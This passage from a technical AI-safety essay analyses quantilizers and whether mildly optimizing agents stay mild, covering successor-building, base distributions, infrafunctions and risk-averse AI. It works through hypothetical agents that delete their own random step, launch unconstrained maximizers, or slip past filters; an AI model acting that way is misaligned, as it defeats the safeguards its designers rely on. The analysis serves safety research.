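This case doesn't refute the derivation, because it violates the premise. If every plan has a gap of 1,000, the average gap is 1,000, not 1. But the quantilizer's code doesn't check the premise. It ranks plans and draws one in the same way whether ε is 1 or 1,000. The first commenter agreed that simply assuming the premise seems wrong. Whether a quantilizer is stable in this sense therefore depends on its base distribution and proxy as well as its decision rule.

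The two commenters had different base distributions in mind. The one who replied was thinking of what people do through a particular user interface, which leaves building a successor as the main worry. The first commenter was thinking of a much broader distribution that excludes some behaviour and allows the rest, since a list of approved behaviours would restrict the agent's abilities too much. A narrow distribution makes a small ε more believable but gives the agent fewer actions to choose from.

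The counterexample may also arise in practice. In the discussion under his forum post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, which is about choosing q from evidence, Jeremy Gillen expects people to need a mildly optimizing first AGI (artificial general intelligence) to help solve alignment more permanently, and then to make a more powerful AGI. If the agent's task is to design a successor, every plan in γ produces one. Even if all these successors are strong optimizers, ε can be small, but only if nearly all the successors that people tend to design are good.

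### Checking the premise

The commenter who made the original argument also raised a serious objection to treating γ as known to be safe. To estimate γ's average harm, designers would have to run many plans drawn from it, inevitably including some of the most dangerous ones.

Testers would need about 3,000 runs without launching a maximizer to be 95% confident that γ(M) is below 0.001, the same as the number of clean records they would need. But a run can do real harm. If the true rate is exactly 0.001, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999^3000) of launching at least one maximizer during the test.

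Records of human behaviour avoid this problem, since people have already carried out the plans. But they show only the harm that has already been discovered, and a plan that destroyed everyone would leave no records.

Gillen proposes measuring the proxy's quality with a generalization bound, an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new cases of the same kind as its training data. The simplest way to get one is to hold back some examples, test the model on them and add a margin for chance. This would let designers derive q from evidence instead of picking it by hand.

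Such bounds can be loose. Gillen cites one that limits a handwritten-digit classifier's error to about 16%, when its estimated true error is 1.8%. Suppose designers had an equally loose bound on the gap between U and V, both utilities ran from 0 to 1, and a harmful successor had the maximum cost of 1. Then ε would be 0.16, and the probability of drawing from M would be at most 0.16/q. This limit is 32% at q = 0.5, and below q = 0.16 it exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. Someone would also have to judge the true utility of every test plan, including plans whose harm takes years to appear.

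*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is more pessimistic. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimizes for it. The paper argues that nobody can predict where this will happen, so general-purpose AI systems need a principled limit on how hard they optimize. A quantilizer has such a limit, but if designers can't estimate the average gap either, they are still guessing when they choose q.

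### Counting everything the successor does

Even if ε is correct, the cost bound limits only the harms counted in ε. The proof works for any cost function, so it needs no change to cover successors, as long as the cost of a plan includes any harm the successor ever does.

Suppose the garage's designers count only the harm done by the evening of the job. Each of the ten plans that launch a maximizer does 0.1 units of harm by then and 1,000 in total. Under γ, the average harm by evening is 0.0001, so the bound for a 0.01-quantilizer is 0.01. This bound holds, but the quantilizer's expected total harm is 100. Any fixed cutoff date would miss the harm done by a maximizer that waits until afterwards.

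The cost must also depend only on the plan, not on who carries it out. A mechanic who starts a search program probably watches it and switches it off when it does something odd. If an AI system starts the same program on a thousand servers and leaves it unwatched while working on the next car, the harm may be far greater, although the records describe both plans as "run a search program". If the AI's version has 50 times the cost, the expected cost can be up to 50/q times the figure that designers measured for people. A plan therefore has to specify the supervision and the computing power, and γ has to describe how often people carry out that exact plan.

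### Hidden benefits

The cost bound assumes that no plan has a negative cost, which means that U never leaves out a benefit. Carey works out what happens when it does. Write V as U plus a hidden part I, which can be good or bad. If I is never more than c, and averages at least −k under γ, then

expected V ≥ expected U − k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

When c is zero, this is the ordinary guarantee. The last term accounts for possible hidden benefits, and it can be large because benefits can offset harms in the average.

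Suppose that 100 of the garage's 10,000 plans, again the highest-scoring ones, launch a maximizer at a hidden loss of 1,000 each. Another 9,000 plans also treat rust that the customer didn't know about, a hidden benefit of 10 each. Under γ, the losses average 10 and the benefits average 9, so the net hidden loss is 1. A 0.01-quantilizer draws only from the 100 dangerous plans, so it loses 1,000. The ordinary guarantee with k = 1 would wrongly limit the expected loss to 100. Carey's version, with c = 10, gives a limit of 1,090.

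The argument from ε avoids this mistake because it counts gaps in both directions. In this example, ε has to be at least 19, not 1. But designers then need stronger evidence, because knowing that human jobs turn out about as well as U predicts on average doesn't show that ε is small.

If hidden benefits have no upper limit, Carey proves that imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. If benefits are unlimited but losses are limited, the best guarantee comes from imitating or maximizing, depending on the numbers, and never from quantilizing.

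The assumption is harder to defend for successors than for paint jobs, because a successor that works for decades could do great hidden good as well as great harm.

In Carey's experiments, only the pinball game met the assumption, because the only hidden part of its score was a penalty. But quantilizing did best on the hopping robot, where it had no guarantee.

### Drawing without a biased search

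The bound applies to an agent that draws from exactly the right distribution. A simple way to do this is to find the cutoff score, draw plans from γ and discard any that score below the cutoff. On average, this takes 1/q draws for each plan kept, which is ten draws for q = 0.1 but a million for q = 0.000001. Designers would be tempted to replace this method with a search for high-scoring plans.

Such a search may find some plans more easily than others. Gillen proves a general form of the cost bound that shows the effect. Let w(a) be the weight that the actual process gives plan a relative to γ, so that the chance of choosing a is proportional to γ(a) · w(a). The expected cost is then at most 1/q times that of γ, with

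q = (average of w under γ) / (largest value of w).

For an exact quantilizer, the weight w is 1 above the cutoff and 0 below it, so the effective q is the usual q. Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer in the garage has 10,000 plans, ten of them dangerous, and its search is ten times as likely to find each dangerous plan as each of the other 990 in the top tenth. The average weight is (990 × 1 + 10 × 10)/10,000 = 0.109 and the largest is 10, so the effective q is 0.109/10, or about 0.011. The chance of launching a maximizer rises from 1% to 9.2%, although the designers still think of the agent as a 0.1-quantilizer.

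The agent could correct the bias if it knew the weights, in this case by throwing away nine out of ten of the dangerous plans it finds. This requires a search that can find every plan in the top fraction, and a way to calculate how likely the search was to find each one.

The search runs before the draw, so the quantilizer's limit on each plan's probability doesn't apply to it. If the search is itself a powerful optimizer and can affect anything outside the agent, the random choice at the end comes too late to limit those effects.

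Carey's experiments also relied on approximations. The quantilizers had only a sample of human play, not the base distribution it came from, and used neural networks trained to imitate the best of that sample. Carey notes that both steps could break the guarantee. The hopping robot also departed from the theory by using the average of the movements its network predicted at each joint instead of drawing one at random. If half the players push a joint forwards and half push it back, the average is to leave it still, which none of them do. The guarantee doesn't cover an action that has zero probability under γ, since its hidden cost could be anything.

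A commenter on a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

### One draw over whole policies

Building a maximizer usually takes several steps, so the gap between drawing once and drawing separately at each step can grow very large. Carey treats a task with many steps as a single choice of policy, scored on the whole episode, where a policy specifies what to do in each situation that might arise.

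Suppose building a successor takes five steps, each with a probability of 0.01 under γ given the steps before it. The probability of completing all five is then 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes one draw over policies can raise this to at most one in a billion. If it quantilizes each step separately, it can raise the probability of each step to 0.1, and the probability of completing all five to 0.1^5, or one in 100,000.

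| Steps in the build | Probability under γ | Limit with one draw over policies | Limit with a draw at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−2 | 10^−1 | 10^−1 |
| 2 | 10^−4 | 10^−3 | 10^−2 |
| 5 | 10^−10 | 10^−9 | 10^−5 |
| 10 | 10^−20 | 10^−19 | 10^−10 |

With q = 0.01 at each step, the limit is 1 however long the build is, so the agent could complete it every time.

Designers could compensate by making each step milder. To keep the total increase to a factor of ten over five steps, each step needs a q of 0.1^(1/5), or about 0.63. Over 100 steps, q would have to be about 0.98, which makes the agent little more than an imitator.

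A better method is to work out the quantilizer's distribution over whole policies, then choose each step with the probability that this distribution gives it, given the steps already taken. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole policy, so the limit for the five-step build stays at one in a billion. The commenter on the infrafunctions post uses this method to extend the argument to agents that act many times.

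The agent has to compare complete policies before it takes its first step. The commenter considers this one of the two core problems of reflective stability, since a realistic agent would need to plan only its next few actions. One reader of Gillen's post noted that splitting the policies exactly into separate parts would avoid the problem, but doubted that exact splits are common. Gillen hoped that some approximate splits would change q only slightly, but had not yet worked on the question.

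### An exact solution for small worlds

*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows how to plan over whole policies without listing them when the world is modeled as a finite Markov decision process. This standard model has a limited number of states and actions. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state.

In this setting, each state s has a known reward R(s) and an unknown, nonnegative penalty. An adversary chooses the penalties, but their average under a trusted reference policy σ can be at most 1. The agent looks for the policy π that guarantees the most reward after subtracting η times the average penalty, where η > 0 sets how cautious the agent is. Kosoy calls this policy "quantilal".

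Let Z(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s, with later times counting for less. The adversary does the most damage by putting the whole penalty on the state whose share the agent has increased most. The agent therefore maximizes

average reward − η · max over s of [Z_π(s) / Z_σ(s)].

The ratio in brackets corresponds to 1/q. If η is 0.01, raising the largest ratio from 1 to 10 lowers the agent's guaranteed reward by 0.09, so the agent does so only if the average reward rises by more than 0.09.

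Kosoy had earlier shown how to approximate the quantilal policy to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, meaning that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The 2018 post gives an exact method that also runs in polynomial time. It turns the problem into a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the constraints keep these frequencies consistent with how the environment behaves.

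The program also rules out any state that the reference policy never reaches. If "a maximizer is running" is such a state, the quantilal policy never enters it, however many small steps lead there. If instead the reference policy spends 0.1% of its weighted time in that state and the largest ratio is 10, the agent spends at most 1% of its weighted time there. The limit therefore covers the agent's whole course of action, even though the agent acts one step at a time.

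For real successors, weighting harm by when it happens is a weakness. If each day counts for 1% less than the day before, harm that starts after a year gets about 2.6% of its full weight, and harm that starts after three years gets less than 0.002%. A maximizer that waits before doing damage would therefore add very little to the weighted total.

The method also needs a complete list of states and their transition probabilities. Its running time grows moderately with the number of states, but that number doubles with each yes-or-no fact added to the description. A world described by 100 such facts has 2^100 states, or about 10^30. Describing everything a capable successor might do would take far more states.

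### When the successor is also a quantilizer

In the mildest case, a quantilizer hands control to another quantilizer. No published work appears to analyse chains of quantilizers, but the cap on single plans is enough to work out the main possibilities.

Suppose first that every successor is a 0.1-quantilizer that draws from the original γ. Each plan is then at most ten times as likely as under γ, even for the hundredth successor. The increases don't multiply, because each successor draws from γ and not from its predecessor's distribution. But every generation could draw a plan from M. With ten dangerous plans in 10,000, the risk is 1% per generation and about 18% over 20 generations.

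The increases do multiply if each successor uses its predecessor's behaviour as its base distribution. This could happen without anyone intending it, for instance if the garage retrained its model of normal work every year on records of the jobs that its AI system had done. The top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth:

| Generation | Part of the original γ it draws from | Chance of launching a maximizer |
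|---|---|---|
| 1 | top 10% | 1% |
| 2 | top 1% | 10% |
| 3 | top 0.1% | 100% |

Every agent in the table is a 0.1-quantilizer relative to its own base distribution, yet the third launches a maximizer on its first job. To limit the total increase over three generations to a factor of ten, each agent would need a q of about 0.46.

If a quantilizer designs its own successor, a less mild successor (one with a smaller q) ranks at least as high as a milder one with the same γ, because its expected proxy utility is never lower. Suppose γ gives a probability of 0.0005 each to building a 0.1-quantilizer and to building a maximizer, and both plans rank near the top. A 0.1-quantilizer is equally likely to choose either plan, but a 0.0005-quantilizer always builds the maximizer if that plan ranks first.

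The parent's cost bound still covers this choice if the cost of each plan includes everything the successor does. Suppose the average cost under γ is 1 before any plans to build quantilizers are included. Adding such plans with a total probability of 0.01 and an expected cost of 10 each raises the average by at most 0.1, so the limit for a 0.1-quantilizer rises from 10 to at most 11. The limit holds for any q and base distribution the successors have, because their choices are already counted in the expected cost of 10. The bound doesn't cover the yearly retraining, because the garage's staff do that themselves and it isn't part of any plan the quantilizer draws.

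## Whether a quantilizer would remove its own randomness

The limit of γ(M)/q depends on the agent drawing its plans at random. If a quantilizer deleted the random step from its code, the limit would not apply to anything it did afterwards. A short argument suggests that a capable agent would want to delete that step.

### The linearity objection

Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so the expected utility of a random mixture of actions is the weighted average of the expected utilities of those actions. An average is never higher than the largest number in it, so the mixture is never better than its best action.

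Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.5 has four possible actions, each with probability 0.25 under γ, and their proxy utilities are 10, 8, 2 and 0. It chooses between the top two with equal probability, so its expected proxy utility is 9. If it always took the top action, it would get 10. An agent that judges its own code by U therefore has a reason to delete the random step.

*Infrafunctions Proofs*, a companion page to Diffractor's *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, proves in general that a distribution maximizes expected utility exactly when it puts all its probability on options tied for best. If a distribution gives some probability to a worse option, moving that probability to a better one raises the expected utility. An agent can therefore keep choosing at random between options that tie exactly for best, but exact ties are rare.

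The objection shows that a quantilizer ranks deleting its random step above keeping it. How soon it acts on that ranking depends on how it chooses changes to its code. If it quantilizes over them, the usual cap limits the probability of the deletion, and the risk adds up over many decisions, as it does for building a maximizer. If a separate self-improvement routine always takes the highest-scoring change, it will delete the random step at the first opportunity.

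Diffractor argues that a safety proposal based on random behaviour need not fail once the agent can rewrite itself, after first concluding that every such proposal must. The argument depends on giving the agent a goal under which a mixture can be better than any of its parts.

### Scoring a choice on its worst case

Suppose an agent has to choose A or B and doesn't know which of two utility functions is correct. One gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0, and the other does the reverse. If the agent always chooses A, or always chooses B, its expected utility could be 0. If it tosses a fair coin, its expected utility is ½ under both functions. An agent that maximizes its worst-case expected utility will therefore toss the coin.

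An infrafunction is a set of utility functions that an agent uses to score distributions over actions. A distribution's score is its lowest expected utility under any function in the set. The linearity argument fails here because the function that gives the lowest expected utility can change with the distribution.

The imagined adversary picks the worst function after seeing the agent's probabilities but before seeing how the coin lands. If the adversary could see the result first, tossing the coin would gain the agent nothing.

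Diffractor's Fundamental Theorem of Infrafunctions gives a second way to describe the same object. Any such set of utility functions produces a concave score, meaning that a mixture scores at least as well as the average of its parts. Conversely, every concave score that meets a mild continuity condition comes from exactly one set of utility functions that is closed, contains all mixtures of its members, and contains any continuous function that is at least as high everywhere as one of its members. Adding those higher functions doesn't change the score, since they never determine the worst case.

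This makes the theorem quite general. If designers want a random choice to be optimal, they will probably need a concave score, and any agent with such a score is implicitly guarding against some set of possible goals. Finding that set can be hard. For example, Diffractor doesn't know what uncertainty about a utility function would lead an agent to use softmax.

### The doubt that makes an agent quantilize

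For quantilizing, the set is known. It contains every function V whose average gap from U under γ is at most ε. The ε/L argument about harmful successors starts from the same condition, but there it was something the designers knew, while here it is what the agent itself believes about its goal. The agent believes that U is a corrupted copy of the true utility and that the corruption is small on average over ordinary behaviour, and it believes nothing else about the corruption.

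Let μ be the distribution from which the agent draws its action. As with Kosoy's penalties, the adversary does the most damage at the action whose probability the agent has raised most. It can lower the value of an action a by up to ε/γ(a), so the worst-case score is

expected U under μ − ε · (largest value of μ(a)/γ(a)).

For a q-quantilizer that draws only whole actions, the largest ratio is 1/q. Taylor showed that no distribution with the same largest ratio has a higher expected U. So the best response to this kind of doubt is always to quantilize, with a q that depends on ε and the scores.

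In the example with four actions, ε = 1 lets the adversary take 4 off the value of any one action:

| What the agent does | Expected U | Largest μ/γ | Worst case, ε = 1 | Worst case, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always takes the 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8.4 |
| mixes the 10 and the 8 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 8.2 |
| mixes the 10, the 8 and the 2 | 6.67 | 1.33 | 5.33 | 6.13 |
| mixes all four | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4.6 |

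With ε = 1, the agent would lower its score from 7 to 6 by rewriting itself as a maximizer of U, so it keeps its random step. With ε = 0.4, the maximizer scores higher, so the agent has as much reason to delete that step as the linearity objection implies.

The agent maximizes when ε is below 0.5. Mixing the top two is best from 0.5 to 3.5, and mixing the top three is best from 3.5 to 5. Above 5, the agent imitates γ. So the agent keeps only as much randomness as its doubts about U justify. If it learned enough about its designers' wishes to bring ε down from 1 to 0.4, it would become a maximizer while following the same principle. The randomness lasts only if the corruption is unfixable, as Diffractor describes it.

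Setting q = 0.5 would make the agent stable only if ε were between 0.5 and 3.5. To get stability for other values of ε, designers would have to fix ε and let the agent work out q.

But an agent that works out q loses one of the quantilizer's protections. With a fixed q, only the order of the plans matters, but with a fixed ε, the size of their scores matters too. Return to the garage with 10,000 equally likely plans, and suppose that the 9,990 harmless plans score 1 each while the ten that launch a maximizer score B each. For any q from 0.001 to 1, the agent's worst-case score is

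1 + 0.001 · (B − 1)/q − ε/q.

With ε = 1 and B = 500, this is highest at q = 1, so the agent imitates γ and launches a maximizer once in a thousand jobs. With B = 2,000, it is highest at q = 0.001, and the agent launches a maximizer on every job. If ε is 1, that is the right decision, because the ten plans are overrated by at most 1,000 each on average and so are still worth at least 1,000 each on average. If the designers have underestimated ε, the same calculation leads the agent to cause the disaster that quantilizing was meant to prevent.

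An error in γ is dangerous in the same way. Suppose people take the action worth 8 only 2.5% of the time, but the agent's model assigns it a probability of 25%. With ε = 1, that action could then be overrated by as much as 40. The agent still believes that mixing the top two actions guarantees it 7, when the true worst case is 9 − ½ · 40 = −11. One reader of the post worried that worst-case reasoning brings maximization back in. The agent does maximize, and the accuracy of the score it maximizes depends on its ε and γ.

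### The Ball Theorem

Diffractor's Ball Theorem covers a family of measures of how far V may lie from U, one for each number p from 1 to infinity. For finite p, the measure is the p-th root of the average of |U(a) − V(a)|^p under γ. This is the average gap when p = 1 and the root mean square gap, which gives large errors more weight, when p = 2. As p grows towards infinity, the measure approaches the largest gap on any action that γ includes.

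Suppose the agent believes only that the gap is at most ε by the chosen measure. The theorem states that its worst-case score is

expected U under μ − ε · ‖μ/γ‖ᵣ, where 1/p + 1/r = 1.

The term ‖μ/γ‖ᵣ measures how far the agent has departed from γ. It is the r-th root of the average, under γ, of (μ(a)/γ(a))^r. The best distribution then has the form

μ(a) = k · γ(a) · max(U(a) − b, 0)^(p − 1),

where b is a cutoff no higher than the best score and k > 0 makes the probabilities add up to 1.

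With p = 1, r is infinite and the penalty depends on the largest ratio, as before. The exponent p − 1 is 0, so every action above the cutoff keeps its relative weight from γ, which is quantilization. With p = 2, the agent multiplies each action's probability under γ in proportion to how far the action exceeds the cutoff, so an action that exceeds it by three times as much as another gets three times the multiplier. With p infinite, r is 1 and the penalty is ε for every distribution over the actions that γ includes. The penalty then can't affect the choice, so the agent maximizes U over those actions.

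The four actions show the difference, this time with ε = 2:

| Limit on the gap | Probability of the 10 | Probability of the 8 | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| average gap at most 2 (p = 1) | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| root-mean-square gap at most 2 (p = 2) | 69% | 31% | 6.35 |
| gap at most 2 on every action (p = ∞) | 100% | 0% | 8 |

Whether the agent stays mild depends on where it thinks the errors in U might be. It spreads its choice over many actions if it believes that U could be badly wrong about a few rare ones. But spreading the choice gains nothing if the agent believes that U is never wrong by more than 2, so a quantilizer with that belief should turn itself into a maximizer.

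The proof of the penalty formula uses Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product. The formula for the best distribution comes from a looser argument, which solves the condition that shifting a tiny amount of probability from one action to another must not raise the score at the optimum. *Infrafunctions Proofs* describes this derivation as done to a physicist's standard of rigor. The case p = 1 doesn't depend on it, since Taylor and Kosoy had each proved versions of that result years earlier.

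### After the coin has landed

An agent can approve of tossing a coin and then refuse to act on the result. Suppose the agent with ε = 1 decides to take the 10 on heads and the 8 on tails, and the coin lands tails. If it now scores its options from scratch, taking the 8 has a worst case of 8 − 4 = 4, while tossing again has a worst case of 7, so it tosses again. It would also have tossed again after heads, because taking the 10 has a worst case of 6.

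Such an agent never acts. It would also pay 0.5 for each new toss, because 6.5 is better than both 6 and 4. Anyone selling tosses could therefore take everything it had. Sally had a similar problem on the game show.

Diffractor's remedy is a rule for updating the infrafunction after the agent has observed some history h. Each utility function V in the set is replaced by

(probability of h) · V + (the expected amount that V receives from all the other ways things could have gone).

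An ordinary maximizer can ignore what it would have done in other branches because it has only one utility function, and multiplying that function by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which action is best. An infrafunction contains many functions, and the other branches add a different constant to each, which affects which function is the worst case.

After tails, the two functions that matter most are the one in which the 10 is overrated by 4 and the one in which the 8 is overrated by 4. The agent would have taken the 10 on heads, which contributes ½ · 6 = 3 under the first function and ½ · 10 = 5 under the second.

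| After tails, the agent... | If the 10 is overrated | If the 8 is overrated | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes the 8 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 7 |
| tosses again | 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 | 5 + 3.5 = 8.5 | 6.5 |
| takes the 10 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 |

When the agent also counts the other branch, obeying the coin is best. On heads it is already exposed to an error in the 10, so on tails it prefers to take the other risk.

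The Dynamic Consistency theorem generalizes this. Judged by the original infrafunction, an agent that follows the updated one after h does at least as well as an agent that switches to any other infrafunction, including a single utility function. This holds because the updated score of a policy for the rest of the game equals the original score of the complete policy, with the agent's behaviour in other branches held fixed. The agent could already choose any behaviour that a replacement goal would lead to after h.

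Diffractor calls the dependence on other branches undesirable. Because of it, an agent can't preserve its goal just by copying it into a successor. If the agent's coin landed tails and it built a successor with the original infrafunction but no record of what the agent would have done on heads, the successor would start tossing coins again. The theorem also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for a given environment, but a machine with limited computing power can only approximate that policy.

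### Keeping a goal and keeping a safeguard

Diffractor presents dynamic consistency as necessary for an agent to leave its goal unchanged. The commenter who made the ε/L argument objected that wanting to keep the same infrafunction has little to do with reflective stability. The commenter uses "reflective stability" to mean that an agent almost never gets around its own safeguard.

A small change to the example shows that an agent can be dynamically consistent even though its safeguard fails. Suppose the action worth 10 is to launch a program that maximizes U. With ε = 1, the agent's best policy is still to mix the top two actions. It keeps its infrafunction, follows the coin flip, and has no incentive to rewrite itself, but it launches a maximizer half the time.

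Conversely, an agent whose proxy drifts from pink cars to blue ones hasn't kept its goal, but it never bypasses its own random draw if its base distribution contains no plans to build optimizers.

Another reader used a broader definition, on which a stable agent wouldn't want to change its method of reasoning. An addict who takes a drug but would rather not want it is unstable in this sense. The two commenters tested both definitions on causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the act that causes the best results. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave a smaller sum on the table. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both the box and the smaller sum, and so finds the box empty. If it saw the problem coming, it would rewrite itself beforehand as an agent that leaves the smaller sum, so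 it is unstable by the broader definition. The narrower definition hardly applies, because the agent has no safeguard to lose. The first commenter conceded the point about causal decision theory and said that the narrower sense was the one intended.

The narrower definition is the relevant one for whether a quantilizer will build a maximizer. An infrafunction meets it only if the agent applies its doubts to what its successors do. In the version above, the agent drew a plan, and "launch the program" was one plan with a probability of 0.25 under γ. Suppose instead that γ describes the final actions, whoever carries them out, and that the agent can let a helper choose among the original four. If the helper maximizes U, it always takes the action that U scores at 10, and the worst case is 6. If the helper tosses a coin between that action and the one scored at 8, the worst case is 7, so the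 agent now prefers to build the mild helper.

A plain quantilizer has no such preference. It ranks the maximizer first, scoring it 10 and the other helper 9. Diffractor's approach does add something here. The commenter agreed that an agent that randomizes because of a worst-case calculation will build helpers that randomize for the same reason, as long as the calculation treats the helpers' actions like the agent's own.

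The preference gets stronger when a maximizing helper might find something new. If γ gives an action a probability of 1 in 1,000, then with ε = 1 the agent has to allow for the action being overrated by as much as 1,000. A helper certain to take that action would be worth building only if the action's estimated value were above 1,000. If γ gives the action no probability at all, there is no limit to how much it could be overrated, and the agent won't build any helper that might take it.

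All this requires a γ that covers helpers' actions and a way to predict those actions. An infrafunction defined only over the agent's own policies saves little work, because someone must already have traced the consequences of most policies to show that ε is small. As a workaround, the commenter suggests drawing simple boundaries around familiar situations and making the agent more pessimistic outside them.

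### Doubt in decision theory

An agent can be unsure of its goal and still gain nothing by randomizing. Suppose it rates two options at 10 and 8 but thinks one of them is overrated by 4, and considers each equally likely to be the overrated one. The first option is then worth 8 on average, the second is worth 6, and an equal mix is worth 7. Averaging over the possible errors makes expected utility linear again, so the original objection returns. The agent would keep its randomness only if it didn't assign probabilities to those errors.

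The standard economic model of agents like this comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin expected utility* (1989). Their agent has one utility function but a set of probability distributions, and it judges each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and there is a prize for naming the colour of the next ball drawn. Whichever colour the agent names, the balls might all be the other colour, leaving it no chance of winning. Tossing a coin to choose the colour gives a chance of one half whatever the urn contains.

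An infrafunction reverses this model, since the probabilities of the agent's own actions are known but the utility function is uncertain. The closest match in economics, Maccheroni's *Maxmin under risk* (2002), predates Diffractor's post. It gave the exact conditions under which a person's choices between lotteries fit a rule that compares lotteries by their worst expected utility over a set of utility functions. Maccheroni interpreted this as caution from someone who is unsure how good the outcomes are.

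Later work linked mixing to doubt more broadly. Cerreia-Vioglio (2009), in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, showed that convex preferences over lotteries, which favour mixtures, amount to pessimism and a lack of confidence about the value of outcomes or about one's future tastes. Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, described an agent that likes to hedge whether or not it knows the probabilities. It treats unknown probabilities as Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent does and evaluates known ones using the worst of a set of distortions.

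These models all give up the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a mixture of X and Z to the same mixture of Y and Z. With ε = 1, the agent in the example prefers always taking the 10 (worth 6) to always taking the 8 (worth 4). But the preference reverses when each is mixed half and half with the 10, because the 10 mixed with itself is still worth 6, while the 8 mixed with the 10 is worth 7. An agent must break the axiom to prefer a mixture to all of its parts. Breaking it also leads a careless agent to pay for toss after toss, and avoiding that requires the branch-dependent update.

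Diffractor proves that the geometric mean of a collection of non-negative utility functions is also an infrafunction, so the worst case isn't the only alternative to an ordinary average. Nash bargaining, a standard model of fair compromise, uses this mean to combine the interests of several parties. Diffractor saw the mathematics as a theory of guarantees, while a reader who had worked on geometric averaging saw it as a theory of compromise.

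The two approaches can lead to different actions. If either the 10 or the 8 is overrated by 4, the geometric mean is √(6 × 10), or about 7.7, for taking the 10, and 7 for the equal mixture. An agent that combined its doubts this way would drop the coin that the worst-case agent keeps. A concave score therefore makes an agent's randomness stable only if it is concave enough, in the right places, for the mixture to score highest.

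Even then, an agent that keeps its randomness may be unsafe. A score that subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from γ is also concave, so an agent with that score has a reason to keep choosing randomly. But Cohen and colleagues found that an agent under a KL limit learned to say nothing.

### Reasoning out of risk aversion

A neighbouring debate asks whether a capable AI would argue itself out of caution about money. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. A misaligned AI with such preferences would accept a modest, reliable wage over a risky attempt to seize power. The recommended utility function is

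u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how cautious it is. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the AI's attitude to a given gamble doesn't change as it gets richer. With α = 0.01, the AI would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of owning the universe.

That looks like a preference a clever agent would abandon on reflection. Forethought agrees that it seems unwise, but finds it hard to see what would push an AI to give it up. The AI maximizes the expected value of u, so it satisfies all the usual axioms, including independence, and nobody can exploit it with the standard sequences of bad trades.

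Repeating a gamble doesn't change the AI's choice either. Many cautious agents will turn down a favourable gamble once but accept a long series of them, because the luck evens out, and such an agent might start to ignore risk whenever it expected to face the same choice often. Forethought's example is a choice between $40 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. The AI wants to minimise the average of e^(−0.01w). Each certain $40 multiplies that average by 0.670 and each gamble multiplies it by 0.684, so the certain money is better in a single round and better still over a hundred, even though a hundred gambles have about a 97% chance of paying more in total.

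A reader of Forethought's newsletter offered geometric averaging as further evidence that caution can survive reflection. Forethought replied that geometric averaging appears to reject the independence axiom, whereas its own proposal is compatible with maximizing expected utility. It drew the same contrast with quantilizers, which it considers similar in spirit.

This difference explains why the linearity objection doesn't apply to a risk-averse AI. Its caution is part of its utility function, and it has no random step to remove. It also judges a helper's gambles by the same utility function it uses for its own gambles, so it has a reason not to let a risk-neutral helper bet everything on its behalf. In this it resembles the infrafunction agent whose doubts cover final actions.

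But a risk-averse AI isn't mild, and risk aversion doesn't protect against a flawed goal. If the proxy assigns a certain value of 10 to one action and a certain value of 8 to another, the AI always takes the first, even if the proxy badly overrates it. Forethought acknowledges that an AI that was risk-averse about human welfare, and valued nothing else, might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of a worse fate. It therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare.

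Real AIs could only approximate these preferences, and Forethought accepts that this might leave them open to exploitation. It argues that this wouldn't give them a reason to abandon caution, because any agent with limited computing power has the same weakness, whatever its preferences.

An infrafunction agent can't rely on that defence. Suppose it knows that it will lose track of what it would have done in other branches, and so will give up 0.5 for each new toss. If it expects to do this at least three times, its worst case falls from 7 to at most 5.5. Always taking the 10 guarantees 6, so by its own standard it would do better to become a maximizer. It would do better still to commit to obeying the first toss, which keeps its worst case at 7, but only if it can think of that commitment and make it binding.

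## Proposals for keeping a mild optimizer mild

A plain quantilizer has no uncertainty about U that would give it a reason to stay as it is, so its designers have to keep it mild by other means. The most direct is to remove the plans in M from the base distribution before the agent samples a plan.

### Filtering the base distribution

Suppose γ(M) and q are both 0.001 and the plans in M rank highest. Without a filter, these plans fill the whole top fraction, so the agent is certain to launch a maximizer. A filter that misses 1% of M leaves plans in M with a total probability of 0.00001, and the chance of drawing one falls to 0.00001/0.001, or about 1%.

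That is the upper bound for a filter that misses 1% of M. The actual chance may be lower, depending on which plans the filter misses. It is about 0.1% if only a tenth of M ranks in the top fraction and the misses are random, but it reaches the 1% bound if the filter misses the highest-ranking plans in M.

The true miss rate may also be higher than the measured one, because designers can only test a filter on plans they recognize as belonging to M, and the highest-ranking plans may be the least familiar. A filter that misses 1% of the test examples but 20% of M leaves a 20% chance of selecting a plan from M. Testing at a mild setting may not reveal this. *Embedded Agency* warns that adversaries produced by a system's own optimization don't appear until the optimization is powerful enough. Lowering q to 0.00001 would also make the filter ineffective, because the missed plans would then fill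 the top fraction.

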